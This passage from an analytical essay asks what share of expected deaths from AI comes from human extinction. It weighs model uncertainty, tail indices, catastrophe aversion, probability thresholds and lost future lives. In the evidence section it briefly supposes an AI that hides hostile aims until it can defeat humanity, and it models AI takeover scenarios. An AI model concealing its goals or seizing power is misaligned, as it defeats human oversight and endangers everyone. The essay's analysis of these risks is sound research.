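Most people who think about *p* are unsure of it, and expected deaths depend on its mean, not its median. Suppose that ten models of AI risk each have a one in ten chance of being right. Nine put *p* at one in a million and the tenth puts it at 1%. Expected deaths are then *N* times the mean of the ten probabilities, which is about 0.1%. The tenth model accounts for 99.9% of that mean.

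| Summary of the ten models | Value of *p* | Share from total outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.0001% | 0.13% |
| Geometric mean | 0.00025% | 0.33% |
| Mean | 0.1% | 57% |

The geometric mean, here the tenth root of the product of the ten probabilities, is a common way to combine forecasts. It can be a sensible summary of a group's views, but it gives the wrong number of expected deaths for someone who considers the ten models equally likely to be true.

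Averaging the shares is another mistake. Nine models give a share of 0.13% and one gives 93%, so the average is 9%. This weights the models equally, although the tenth implies 86 million expected deaths and each of the others about 6 million.

### The chance that a calculation is wrong

A very low estimate of *p* is only as good as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability of catastrophe is really the probability given that the calculation is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

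P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

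Flaws can lie in the background theory, the model built from it or the arithmetic. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy. Ord and colleagues use retractions as a lower bound on the rate of serious errors in published work. One statistical estimate is that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals.

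Another of their cases is a safety analysis for a particle collider, which put the annual chance of creating matter that could destroy the Earth below 2 in a billion. The argument took about 30 steps, so a one in 10,000 chance of error at each would add up to a 0.3% chance of a flaw. Two researchers found an actual flaw after the collider had been running for five years. The analysis had ignored that if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it, which makes the Earth's survival weaker evidence of safety. Their corrected estimate was even lower, below one in a trillion, so a flawed argument doesn't always mean the danger is greater.

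Ord and colleagues argue that the possibility of error can raise or lower an estimate in general, but that it raises an estimate of one in a billion because there is almost no room for it to fall. For the same reason, doubt about an argument should lower a probability near 100%, and it makes little difference to one near 10%.

This argument can multiply an estimate of the probability of extinction by a thousand and still leave most expected deaths in smaller disasters. A one in a million chance of extinction contributes 8,000 expected deaths, against 6 million from smaller disasters in the worked example. For *p* to reach the break-even probability of 0.075%, the chance of a flaw multiplied by the chance of extinction given a flaw must be at least that high. If the reassuring argument has a 10% chance of being flawed, the chance of extinction given a flaw must be at least 0.75%. It must be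 at least 7.5% if the chance of a flaw is 1%.

### The exchange with Grilo

In an online discussion, Grilo said he had fitted a power law to forecasts of small AI catastrophes and found a 0.004% chance that an AI malfunction causes human extinction before 2100. The other participant, whose rough guess for extinction by AI was 30%, replied that even someone with 99% confidence in Grilo's model would get most of their probability of extinction from the 1% they gave to other models.

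The arithmetic supports this. If we give 99% of the weight to a 0.004% probability of extinction and 1% to a 30% probability, the mean is about 0.3%. If *M* is 6 million, moving from 0.004% to that mean raises extinction's share of expected deaths from 5% to 80%.

Grilo had answered a similar question about his estimate of the chance of extinction from nuclear war, which was about 6 in a trillion. He said he had allowed for model error by assuming a one in a million chance of extinction if the war left people without enough food. He added that a very uncertain person can still have a tiny best guess, because there are infinitely many orders of magnitude between zero and any small number. But possible values far below an estimate hardly affect the mean. Giving half the weight to a model in which extinction is impossible would halve 6 in a trillion, while giving half to a model with a 1% chance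 of extinction would raise it almost a billionfold.

The asymmetry also limits how far a low-risk model can lower a high estimate. Stephen Clare had used a power law to estimate the risk of extinction from war at 0.01% a year. In the comments on *Can a war cause human extinction?*, he conceded that this was too high and that he should have considered models with lower probabilities. Giving half the weight to a model with effectively no risk would have lowered his estimate only to 0.005%.

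#### What a rival model has to show

The reply to all this is that a rival model should get weight only if there is reason to believe it. Anyone can imagine a model in which extinction has a 30% chance, and giving every such model a 1% weight would make almost anything look catastrophic. Ord and colleagues discuss this problem using the example of dropping a pencil, which they admit nobody can prove is harmless. Since there is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. By this standard, a model of AI extinction deserves weight to the extent that it describes a believable mechanism.

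Grilo agrees that no single model should get all the weight, and points to the 111 curves in his analysis of war. He also thinks closer study of nuclear war has often shown the risk of extinction to be lower than people had assumed, and that the discussion then moves to some less understood part of the problem. That is a reason to discount the next alarming model somewhat. But extinction roughly breaks even in the example when the 30% model gets a weight of 0.25%, and this pattern would justify a lower weight only if such models had a very poor record.

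A rival model may also raise *M*. Suppose the tenth model gives a 1% chance of extinction and a 20% chance of a catastrophe that kills 2 billion people. Its *M* is then 406 million, and the average *M* over the ten models is 46 million. The mean of *p* is still 0.1%, but extinction's share of expected deaths falls from 57% to 15%.

Grilo's critic also pointed out that uncertainty about the tail index raises the probability of extinction even within Grilo's model. Suppose that a disaster kills at least 1 million people and that its toll follows a power law, with any toll above 8 billion counted as 8 billion. If the index is 1.6, the chance that the disaster kills everyone is about 1 in 1.8 million. If the index is equally likely to be 1.1, 1.6 or 2.1, the mean chance is about 1 in 58,000, or 30 times higher. But the heavier tail also makes partial catastrophes more likely, so *M* rises by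 about 40%. Extinction's share of expected deaths rises from 0.2% to 3.6%, which is still too small to change the conclusion.

Grilo used this link between *p* and *M* to challenge his critic, whose guesses implied a 6% chance of extinction within ten years. Grilo assumed a tail index of 1.60, at which a death toll ten times larger is about 40 times less likely. Combined with the 6%, this gave a 239% chance that at least a tenth of humanity dies. No probability can exceed 100%, so he concluded that the 6% was too high. With an index of 0.60, which is closer to the published figures for wars, the same calculation gives 24%, which is possible. Partial catastrophes would then contribute about 430 million expected deaths and extinction 480 million.

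The critic rejected the power law in favour of a model in which a superintelligent AI kills everyone or no one. He put the chance of a disaster that kills about a tenth of humanity at roughly one in a thousand. A model like that raises *p* and leaves *M* almost unchanged. How much a given amount of doubt favours extinction therefore depends on whether the doubt is about the power law's index or about whether AI disasters follow a power law at all.

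### Infinite expected losses

In climate economics, uncertainty about a model has made the expected loss unbounded. Weitzman (2009) calls this result the "dismal theorem" in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*.

Suppose growth in consumption over the next two centuries, after climate damage, follows a bell curve. If economists know how wide the curve is, disastrous outcomes are so rare that they add little to the expected loss. But economists have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations, nearly all from ordinary times, which can't rule out a much wider curve. Averaging over the possible widths produces a Student-t distribution, which looks much like a bell curve in the middle but has a power-law tail.

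Let *z* be the fall in the logarithm of consumption. The density in the tail shrinks in proportion to 1 / *z*^(*n*+*k*), where *n* is the number of observations and *k* reflects prior knowledge. The poorer people become, the more an extra unit of consumption is worth to them, and in Weitzman's model this value grows as e^(*hz*), where *h* measures aversion to risk. The expected value of an extra unit therefore adds up terms of the form

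e^(*hz*) / *z*^(*n*+*k*)

An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the terms grow without limit however many observations there are, and the sum is infinite.

Weitzman makes the expected loss finite by setting a minimum level of consumption, which he derives from how much society would pay to avoid destruction. The minimum is about 1% of present consumption if survival is worth 100 times a year's consumption per person, and about 0.1% if it is worth 1,000 times. Nobody knows the right multiple, and a large enough multiple can make the expected loss arbitrarily large.

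Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. In a later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he explained that for the theorem to hold, the tail has to be very fat or people have to be extremely averse to risk. In his simplified version, the expected value of extra consumption is infinite only if risk aversion is at least one more than the tail index. From falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, he estimated an index of about 4.2, or 2.4 for the very worst cases. At an index of 3, risk aversion would have to be at least 4, which he considers higher than people normally show.

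Nordhaus also finds the assumption about extreme poverty unrealistic, because it implies that society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a hit. He argues that Antarctic ice records rule out more than about 12°C of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Weitzman had already answered that a limit on temperature wouldn't limit the damage, since nobody knows what such temperatures would do to civilisation. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman, 2009), he accepts that economists can easily remove the infinity by cutting off the tail, but says that the answer then depends on obscure details of how they cut it.

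Weitzman and Nordhaus also disagreed about how to combine 22 studies of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. Weitzman treated them as rival models and averaged their probabilities of extreme warming. Nordhaus objected that if the studies are even partly independent measurements of the same quantity, pooling their data would narrow the range and lower the estimated probability of extremes. The ten models of AI risk are closer to Weitzman's case, since nobody has measured *p* and estimates of it differ mostly because people make different assumptions about AI. If the models were ten noisy measurements of *p*, the one that gave 1% would probably be an error.

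### What the cap on deaths changes

The cap of 8 billion deaths keeps expected deaths finite. Each death also counts the same, unlike consumption in Weitzman's model, where the value can grow. Leaving out outcomes with a combined probability of *r* changes the total by at most *rN*, where *N* is the 8 billion cap. If that probability is one in a million, the change is at most 8,000 deaths.

Nordhaus distinguishes "strong tail dominance", in which the answer keeps changing as an analyst includes ever rarer events, from "weak tail dominance", in which the tail matters a great deal but the answer eventually stops changing. Only the weak kind is possible for expected deaths. In the worked example, including every outcome with at least a 5% chance gives 6 million expected deaths, lowering the threshold to 1% gives 86 million, and including rarer outcomes adds nothing. Similarly, the economist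 Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, attributes about half or more of the expected loss from climate change to outcomes that the UN's climate panel would call "extremely unlikely" (a probability of 5% or less).

The expected number of deaths can be finite and still depend heavily on *p*. With *M* fixed at 6 million, raising *p* from one in a million to 10% raises expected deaths from 6 million to 806 million. Much of the difficulty in Weitzman's model is that nobody knows where to set the limit on losses. The limit on deaths is known, so the difficulty here is deciding how much probability to assign to reaching it.

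### Evidence that would change the share

There is little direct evidence about *p*. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes in *Extinction of the human species* that human extinction would take events that have been very improbable in the past or have never happened. Research on AI systems could still shift *p*. For example, a reliable way to detect an AI that hides hostile aims until it can defeat everyone would lower *p*, but it would not prevent most deaths from accidents and deliberate misuse.

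Other evidence, such as studies of how much AI helps terrorists make a pathogen or how many people die when an automated power grid fails, would mainly change *M*. If these studies showed a 10% chance of a disaster that kills a billion people, *M* would rise from 6 million to about 101 million, as in the changed example, and a 1% chance of extinction would no longer dominate.

Evidence that AI systems would spare some people after a takeover would lower *p* and raise *M*. Suppose the 1% chance of extinction in the worked example were split into a 0.5% chance of extinction and a 0.5% chance that half of humanity dies. *M* would rise to 26 million, expected deaths would fall from 86 million to 66 million, and extinction's share of them would fall from 93% to 61%.

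Finding out whether AI systems could seize power would move *p* and *M* in the same direction. With Greenblatt's figures for what happens after a takeover, and 6 million expected deaths from other causes, doubling the chance of takeover from 5% to 10% nearly doubles expected deaths but raises extinction's share of them only from 47% to 48%.

Smaller, more common disasters could also provide a test. Ord and colleagues suggest that if a model predicts how often they happen, people can compare its predictions with the record. Suppose that AI eventually causes ten disasters with more than 1,000 deaths each, and three of them kill more than 10,000. That result is about 160 times more likely under a power law with an index of 0.6 than under one with an index of 1.6. It would raise *M* and the part of *p* that comes from extending the curve. A model in which AI kills either everyone or no one makes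 no prediction about those ten disasters, so they would neither support nor refute its estimate of *p*.

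## Expected-value and risk-averse ways of counting deaths

A count of expected deaths treats every death alike, whether one person dies in an accident or 8 billion die together. A government might instead think that one disaster with a million deaths is worse than a million separate deaths, or that a 1% chance is too small to plan for. Counting deaths in either of these ways can change extinction's share of the total, even if everyone agrees about the probabilities.

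In the worked example, 100 accidents kill 10,000 people each, and there is a 5% chance of a disaster that kills 100 million and a 1% chance of extinction. In an expected-value count, extinction accounts for 93% of the 86 million expected deaths.

### Raising the death toll to a power

One way to make large disasters count for more is to raise the death toll to a power before multiplying by the probability. An event that kills *d* people with probability *p* then contributes

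*p* × *d*^γ

If γ is 1, this is the plain count. If γ is above 1, one event with many deaths counts as worse than the same number of deaths spread over many events, which is catastrophe aversion. If γ is below 1, the spread-out deaths count as worse, which Rheinberger and Treich (2016) call catastrophe acceptance in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*.

| Power γ | Share from accidents | Share from the 100-million disaster | Share from extinction | Break-even probability of extinction |
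|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 4% | 8% | 11.7% |
| 0.84 | 9% | 10% | 81% | 0.24% |
| 1 | 1.2% | 5.8% | 93% | 0.075% |
| 1.2 | 0.1% | 2.5% | 97% | 0.027% |
| 2 | Almost none | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.0008% |

Under the plain count, extinction contributes 16 times as much as the 100-million disaster. A power of 1.2 multiplies that ratio by 80^0.2, or about 2.4, because extinction kills 80 times as many people. Extinction's share rises only from 93% to 97%, since it was already close to 100%. Catastrophe aversion therefore matters most to people who think extinction is improbable. If the probability of extinction were 0.05%, a power of 1.2 would raise its share from 40% to 65%. Catastrophe acceptance reverses the result in the original example only if γ is below about 0.7.

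The power γ also changes when the largest disasters dominate a power law. Each tenfold range of death tolls contributes 10^(γ−*a*) times as much as the range below it, where *a* is the tail index, so the largest disasters dominate if the index is below γ, rather than below 1 as in a plain count. At Cirillo and Taleb's index of 0.62 for epidemics, the largest epidemics dominate a plain count, but the smallest would dominate with a γ of 0.5.

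The choice of γ matters less when the disasters are of similar size. In the forecasts of the experts in the 2022 tournament, extinction accounts for 53% of expected deaths if every partial catastrophe kills 30% of humanity. A γ of 1.2 raises that share to 59%, and a γ of 0.5 lowers it to 38%.

#### What a higher power costs

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths with the certainty of 200 deaths. Expected deaths are 200 in both cases, but he would give priority to the small chance of 200 million deaths because he thinks they would harm society far more than a million times as much as 200 deaths would. For example, the dead might include everyone who knew how to run a country's hospitals or power stations.

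A planner with a γ of 1.2 would agree with Sunstein, but would also accept an accident that was certain to kill almost 2,000 people in order to remove the one-in-a-million chance. The main objection to catastrophe aversion is that it can lead to more expected deaths in this way, and that each person killed in a small accident loses as much as each person killed in a large one.

A simpler form of catastrophe aversion adds a fixed premium. Rheinberger and Treich describe how the judge Richard Posner valued preventing human extinction in 2100 at $336 quadrillion, or $28 million for each of 12 billion people. He chose a high value per life to reflect the horror of extinction, about 3.5 times the roughly $8 million that the US Environmental Protection Agency was using. Giving extinction deaths 3.5 times the weight of other deaths would raise their share in the worked example from 93% to 98%.

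#### What counts as one event

To use the power rule, we also have to decide what counts as one event. Suppose the same software fault causes all 100 accidents. If we count them as one event with a million deaths, their share of the total at a γ of 0.5 falls from 88% to 42%, and extinction's share rises from 8% to 37%. The plain count doesn't change, because 100 accidents with 10,000 deaths each add up to a million deaths however we group them.

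*Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1984) rejects every formula that depends only on the number killed, arguing that accidents also matter as signals of future trouble. A train crash that kills many people may cause little alarm because people understand trains, while a small accident at a new kind of plant may frighten a whole country.

This is a good description of how societies react. But if a small AI accident shows that extinction is more likely than people thought, someone forecasting deaths can account for that warning by raising the probability of extinction. Giving the accident extra weight as well would count the same danger twice.

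### Public attitudes to large accidents

Most surveys suggest that people are not catastrophe-averse. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies that asked people to choose between risks to other people's lives. Thirteen suggest catastrophe acceptance, three suggest catastrophe aversion and three are mixed. In one study, 222 people considered whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident on the London Underground were worse than the same number in separate accidents. The separate accidents were worse according to 67% of them, and 20% thought the single accident was worse.

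An early study suggested the opposite. In *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982) asked participants to choose between the certain death of one unidentified person in a group and an equal, independent risk of death for each member. In a group of 100, each member's risk is 1%, so one death is expected either way, but the independent risks have a 26% chance of killing two or more people. Of 118 participants, 100 preferred the certain death. When other researchers repeated the study, however, 42 of 53 preferred the independent risks.

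The wording of a question can also reverse which option most people choose. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants chose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One response would save exactly 200, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. When the outcomes were worded as lives saved, 72% chose the certain option, but when the same outcomes were worded as deaths, 78% chose the gamble.

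Few of these studies involved more than 1,000 deaths, and all the choices were hypothetical. The 0.84 in the table comes from a study of road accidents with one to six deaths a year, so applying it to 8 billion deaths is a huge extrapolation. People may also feel differently about AI than about roads. A study that included nuclear accidents did find catastrophe aversion, and Rheinberger and Treich suggest that dread and lack of control may explain why.

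Even reliable evidence about people's attitudes might not show how deaths ought to count. Rheinberger and Treich discuss "psychophysical numbing", in which people become less sensitive to each additional death as the total grows. Someone who feels little difference between 1 billion and 2 billion deaths may be unable to imagine either number, and might reject a γ below 1 after thinking about it.

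### Regulators' limits

Some safety regulators build catastrophe aversion into their rules. They draw a frequency–number curve, or FN curve, which shows the yearly chance that a plant causes an accident with more than *n* deaths. They then compare it with a limit. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* gives the general form of the limit as

chance of more than *n* deaths ≤ *C* / *n*^α

where *C* sets the height of the line and α its steepness. An α of 1 is neutral, because an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer. The Dutch limit for hazardous plants uses an α of 2 and a *C* of one in a thousand. Accidents with more than 10 deaths may happen at most once in 100,000 years, and accidents with more than 100 deaths at most once in 10 million years. Authorities can allow a plant to exceed the limit if they give reasons.

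A plant whose FN curve followed the Dutch limit exactly would have a tail index of 2, so most of its expected deaths would come from small accidents rather than the extreme tail. Extending the limit to 8 billion deaths would allow a yearly extinction risk of only about 1 in 64 sextillion (64 followed by 21 zeros). That figure has no practical use, since the Dutch government designed the limit for individual chemical plants and similar sites.

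Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, object that such limits are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions, because a plant that breaches the limit at one death toll fails however low its risk is at others. Suppose one plant has a 1.1 in 10 million yearly chance of an accident that kills just over 100 people, and no other risks. It fails the Dutch test. A second plant has a 1 in 10 million chance of an accident that size, but also the highest permitted chances of accidents that kill just over 10 people and just over one. It passes, although it causes far more expected deaths. Even if we square the death tolls, in line with the limit's α of 2, the second plant's expected harm is about 2.7 times the first's.

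Evans and Verlander prefer to minimise expected disutility, the weighted sum of harm from all accidents. The power rule calculates such a sum, so each disaster contributes a share of the total, unlike under an FN limit.

Dutch advisers on flood defences proposed another rule, which adds three standard deviations (a measure of how widely the number of deaths varies) to the expected number of deaths and compares the total with a limit. In the worked example, the expected number is 86 million and the standard deviation is about 796 million, so the total is about 2.5 billion. Extinction accounts for 99.9% of the variance (the square of the standard deviation), so this rule is even more sensitive to extinction than the expected number alone.

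### Catastrophe aversion and fairness

Spreading risk more equally can make a catastrophe more likely. Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, proved that anyone who prefers equal risks, and judges outcomes only by the number of deaths, must accept the risk of catastrophe rather than avoid it. Suppose one person has a 20% chance of dying and another has none, so at most one can die. If each instead has an independent 10% chance, there is an 18% chance of one death and a 1% chance of two. Expected deaths are 0.2 in both cases, but a planner who prefers equal risks must accept the 1% chance of two deaths.

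Keeney's proof assumes that people's risks are independent, which is false for extinction. Suppose a coin toss decides whether two people both live or both die. Each has a 50% chance of dying. If the toss instead decides which one of them dies, each still has a 50% chance, but they can't both die. A catastrophe-averse planner can choose the second arrangement without making their risks less equal.

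Some people would still choose the first arrangement because it leaves both people with the same fate. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the example of a family of four who must fly when one of four planes is defective and nobody knows which. Each person's chance of survival is the same whether they travel together or separately, but if they travel together, almost certainly none of them will be left grieving for the others. By this reasoning, a 1% chance that everyone dies is better than the certain death of 1% of humanity, because extinction would leave nobody to grieve. Many people find that conclusion hard to accept, often because they also value what humanity might do in the future.

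### Giving worse cases more weight

Another kind of rule changes the weights on probabilities and leaves the death tolls unchanged. John Quiggin developed an early version in *A Theory of Anticipated Utility* (1982), and the philosopher Lara Buchak defends a related one in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). These rules rank outcomes from best to worst, and the weight on each depends on the chance of doing at least as well as that outcome.

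Squaring this chance is a simple way to give bad cases more weight. The worked example has a 99% chance of avoiding extinction. Squaring that gives 98.01%, which leaves a weight of 1.99% for extinction, nearly twice its 1% probability. The table assumes that the two large disasters are independent.

| Case | Deaths | Probability | Weight after squaring | Weighted deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents only | 1 million | 94.05% | 88.5% | 0.9 million |
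| Accidents and the 100-million disaster | 101 million | 4.95% | 9.6% | 9.7 million |
| Extinction | 8 billion | 1% | 1.99% | 159.2 million |
| All cases | | | 100% | 170 million |

The weighted total is about twice the plain count of 86 million, but extinction's share of it is 94%, almost the same as before, because squaring also nearly doubles the weight on the disaster that kills 100 million. Greater risk aversion changes this share very little. If we raise the chance of doing at least as well to the tenth power instead of squaring it, the total rises to about 800 million and extinction's share to 95%.

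Extinction's share changes more when a smaller disaster is likely, because the disaster's weight is then already high and can't grow by as large a factor. If the 100-million disaster had a 60% chance instead of 5%, extinction would account for 57% of expected deaths under the plain count and 66% after squaring.

Buchak argues that a rational person can care about how a gamble's good and bad outcomes are distributed as well as about their average. On this view, two people could agree on how bad and how likely each number of deaths is, disagree about how much to give up to avoid the worst case, and both be rational.

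Critics object that a disaster's weight then depends on unrelated risks. In the table, the case with the 100-million-death disaster has a weight of 9.6%. If the chance of extinction were 50% and that case still had a probability of 4.95%, its weight would be 4.7%. A government deciding how seriously to take the disaster would therefore need to know the chance of extinction, even if its actions on one risk had no effect on the other.

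Banks use a more extreme rule called expected shortfall, which is the average loss over a chosen fraction of the worst cases. International banking rules use the worst 2.5%. For the worst 5% of centuries in the worked example, extinction fills 1 percentage point and the 100-million disaster fills the other 4. The average is

(1% × 8 billion + 4% × 101 million) / 5% = about 1.7 billion deaths

and extinction accounts for 95% of it. An average over the worst 1% would be 8 billion deaths, all from extinction. The rule suits a bank that needs enough money to survive a bad year.

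The main objection to expected shortfall is that it ignores harm outside the worst cases. Suppose AI also causes a disaster that kills 10 million people in a fifth of the centuries in which neither large disaster happens. This adds about 1.9 million expected deaths but doesn't change the expected shortfall, because the worst 5% of cases stay the same. The choice of 5% is also arbitrary.

None of these rules makes extinction important if its probability is very low. At a probability of 0.01%, extinction accounts for 12% of expected deaths under the plain count and 14% of the expected shortfall over the worst 5% of cases.

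### Ignoring small probabilities

Some philosophers, including Bradley Monton in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), think we should treat any probability below some threshold as zero, however bad the outcome. Otherwise, you might have to give your savings to a stranger who claimed the power to kill or save an enormous number of people, because even a tiny chance that the claim was true could outweigh the money.

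*Why De Minimis?* (Adler 2007) describes similar rules as a widespread feature of US risk regulation. These rules often concern the risk to one person, and even a small chance of extinction can be large by that measure. A 1% chance of extinction over a century is about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year for everyone alive. That is about 100 times the Dutch limit for people in homes near new hazardous plants, which TU Delft gives as 1 in a million per year.

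In the worked example, a threshold of 2% removes extinction from the count, leaving 6 million expected deaths, five-sixths of them from the disaster that kills 100 million people. A threshold of 0.5% removes nothing, so extinction again accounts for 93% of expected deaths.

The main objection is that the result depends on how we divide the possible outcomes. The next table keeps the 2% threshold and changes only the descriptions.

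| How the outcomes are divided | Expected deaths counted | Extinction's share |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents, the 100-million disaster, extinction | 6 million | 0% |
| Accidents, any disaster that kills at least 100 million people | 86 million | 93% |
| Accidents, five causes of the 100-million disaster at 1% each, extinction | 1 million | 0% |

In the middle row, the 100-million disaster and extinction have a combined chance of about 6%, so both pass the threshold. In the bottom row, dividing the 100-million disaster into five causes removes it entirely. Dividing a century into years would have a similar effect, because a 5% chance over a century is about 0.05% a year.

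One way to avoid this is to ignore a fixed fraction of the worst cases instead of ignoring individual outcomes. Discarding the worst 2% of centuries would remove extinction and about a fifth of the cases with the 100-million disaster, however we described them. But this method would still ignore extinction whenever its probability was below 2%, and nobody has a convincing reason to choose 2% over 0.5%.

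Hayden Wilkinson argues in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) that refusing to ignore small probabilities is less strange than the alternatives. He compares a series of gambles, each slightly less likely than the one before but with far more at stake. If each gamble is more important than the one before, the last, with a tiny probability and enormous stakes, must be more important than the first. Anyone who ignores small probabilities has to deny that this holds for every gamble in the series. With a threshold of 2%, for example, a 2.01% chance of 100 million deaths counts as about 2 million expected deaths, while a 1.99% chance of 8 billion deaths counts as none.

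The dispute matters less for deaths than for other stakes, because the cap of 8 billion deaths limits how much a very improbable outcome can add to expected deaths. Monton would ignore only probabilities much smaller than 2%, so his threshold would not change the worked example. Ignoring such small probabilities makes much difference only if the stakes can be far larger than 8 billion lives, as when future people count.

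### Unknown probabilities and making a difference

The rules so far assume that people know the probabilities. Someone who is ambiguity-averse dislikes unknown probabilities as well as bad outcomes. One cautious rule is to use whichever plausible probability gives the worst result. If the chance of extinction could be anywhere from 0.01% to 5%, this rule uses 5%, which gives 400 million expected deaths from extinction, or 98.5% of all expected deaths from AI. At 0.01%, the share would be 12%.

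The rule depends heavily on which probabilities seem plausible. Someone who finds a 20% chance of extinction plausible would count four times as many expected deaths from it as someone whose highest plausible figure is 5%. Other disasters can also have unknown probabilities. If the chance of the disaster that kills 100 million people could be as high as 50%, extinction's share would fall from 98.5% to 89%. It is also unclear whether people are ambiguity-averse about disasters. Rheinberger and Treich note that in experiments on unlikely losses, people tend to prefer unknown odds to known ones.

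Ambiguity aversion can also count against trying to prevent extinction. The effect of a malaria programme is fairly well known, while the effect of AI safety research is not. Someone who dislikes uncertainty about what their money will achieve may prefer the malaria programme, even though dislike of uncertainty about humanity's survival favours the research.

Risk aversion can also be applied in two ways. Suppose a donor can either save 1,000 lives for certain or lower the chance of extinction by one in a million, which saves 8,000 lives in expectation. If the donor applies the squaring rule to all deaths in the world, lowering the chance of extinction is worth about 16,000 weighted deaths, and the certain option is worth about 1,000. If the donor applies the rule only to the difference the donation makes, the one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction is squared to one in a trillion.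 Lowering the chance of extinction is then worth 8 billion lives divided by a trillion, or 0.008 lives.

Greaves, Thomas, Mogensen and MacAskill criticise the second approach in *On the Desire to Make a Difference*. They argue that a benevolent person wants the world to be better and shouldn't care who improves it. If thousands of donors each choose a safe option to be sure of making a difference, the combined result can be one they all consider worse. Researchers at Rethink Priorities, an organisation that compares ways of doing good, also separate the wish to avoid the worst outcomes from the wish to make a difference, and find that the two can favour opposite priorities. The wish to make a difference applies to a donor's choices and not to disasters, so extinction's share of expected deaths stays at 93%.

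### Lives never lived

Extinction would also prevent the births of everyone who might have lived later. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war. Counting only deaths reverses this ranking, because with 8 billion people alive, the first war kills 7.92 billion and the second kills only 80 million more.

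Parfit's reason was that the survivors of the first war could rebuild, and civilisation might then last for a very long time. Many people don't consider this when they first compare the two wars. Warren (2019), in *We're not great at thinking about the long-term consequences of catastrophes*, attributes this to a reliance on gut feelings.

The number of future people could be enormous. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that every delay in settling space loses a vast number of possible lives, but that reducing the risk of extinction matters much more than speed. In a later, more cautious calculation, he assumed that 1 billion people live on Earth for another billion years. If each lives for a century, that is 10^16 lives. A 1% chance of extinction then means an expected loss of 100 trillion future lives, in addition to 80 million expected deaths among people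 alive today.

Deaths and lives never lived are different kinds of loss and belong in separate columns. A person who dies loses the rest of their life, while someone who is never born may not lose anything. Some philosophers think creating happy people has no value in itself, and they would leave out the second column. Adding the two would also hide how much the answer depends on the far future. In the worked example, if each life never lived counted as much as a death, extinction would account for more than half of the total at any probability above about 1 in 1.7 billion.

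#### Thorstad's objections

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) argues that such calculations greatly exaggerate the value of preventing extinction. One mistake is to treat risk over the whole future as something people can change today. Bostrom calculated that lowering this total risk by one in 100 million would be worth 100 million lives. But to have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving for a billion years, humanity would need to keep the risk below about two in a million in every century. Many people who worry about extinction put this century's risk at 15% to 20%.

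A second mistake is to forget that humanity could die out later from some other cause. If the risk in every later century is *r*, humanity can expect to survive for another

(1 − *r*) / *r*

centuries after this one. That is 99 centuries if *r* is 1%, but only four if it is 20%. The table assumes a constant population of 8 billion and lives of 100 years, except in the top row, which uses Bostrom's figures.

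| Risk of extinction in each later century | Future lives lost if AI causes extinction now | Expected loss at a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| None for a billion years | 10 million billion | 100 trillion |
| 0.01% | 80 trillion | 800 billion |
| 1% | 792 billion | 7.9 billion |
| 20% | 32 billion | 320 million |

The bottom row is about 300,000 times smaller than the top row but still four times the 80 million expected deaths. Thorstad's remaining objection would lower the figures further. He says many calculations assume that the population stays constant or grows, whereas standard population models give a significant chance that it will fall well below 1 billion.

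Thorstad applies the first two corrections to a cost-effectiveness estimate for spending $250 billion to reduce biological risks. In the most favourable version of the original estimate, the cost was $0.125–$5 per year of life saved. If the risk of extinction is 20% per century, allowing for other risks raises the cost to $50–$200. If the spending also reduces risk only in this century, the cost is $250–$1,000. He estimates that the best global health programmes cost about $100 per year of life saved.

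A high risk of extinction can make preventing it less valuable than it seems. Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a report for Rethink Priorities, develops a model by Toby Ord in which every century has the same risk and the same value. In that model, removing all of this century's risk is worth exactly one century of human life, whether the risk is 1% or 20%. Removing a 20% risk is more likely to save the future than removing a 1% risk, but the future it saves is shorter on average because later centuries carry the same high risk.

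The result changes if the risk falls after this century. Some people expect humanity to pass through a short dangerous period and then become much safer. If they are right, the upper rows of the table are more realistic. Muñoz Morán's report also considers futures in which each century is more valuable than the last. Nobody can observe the risk in later centuries, so the number of lives never lived is far less certain than the number of people who would die.

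The definition of a total outcome also matters more when future people are counted. If 400 million people survived a disaster, they might restore the population within a few centuries, and almost all the lives in the top row of the table could still be lived.

### Risk aversion and the value of survival

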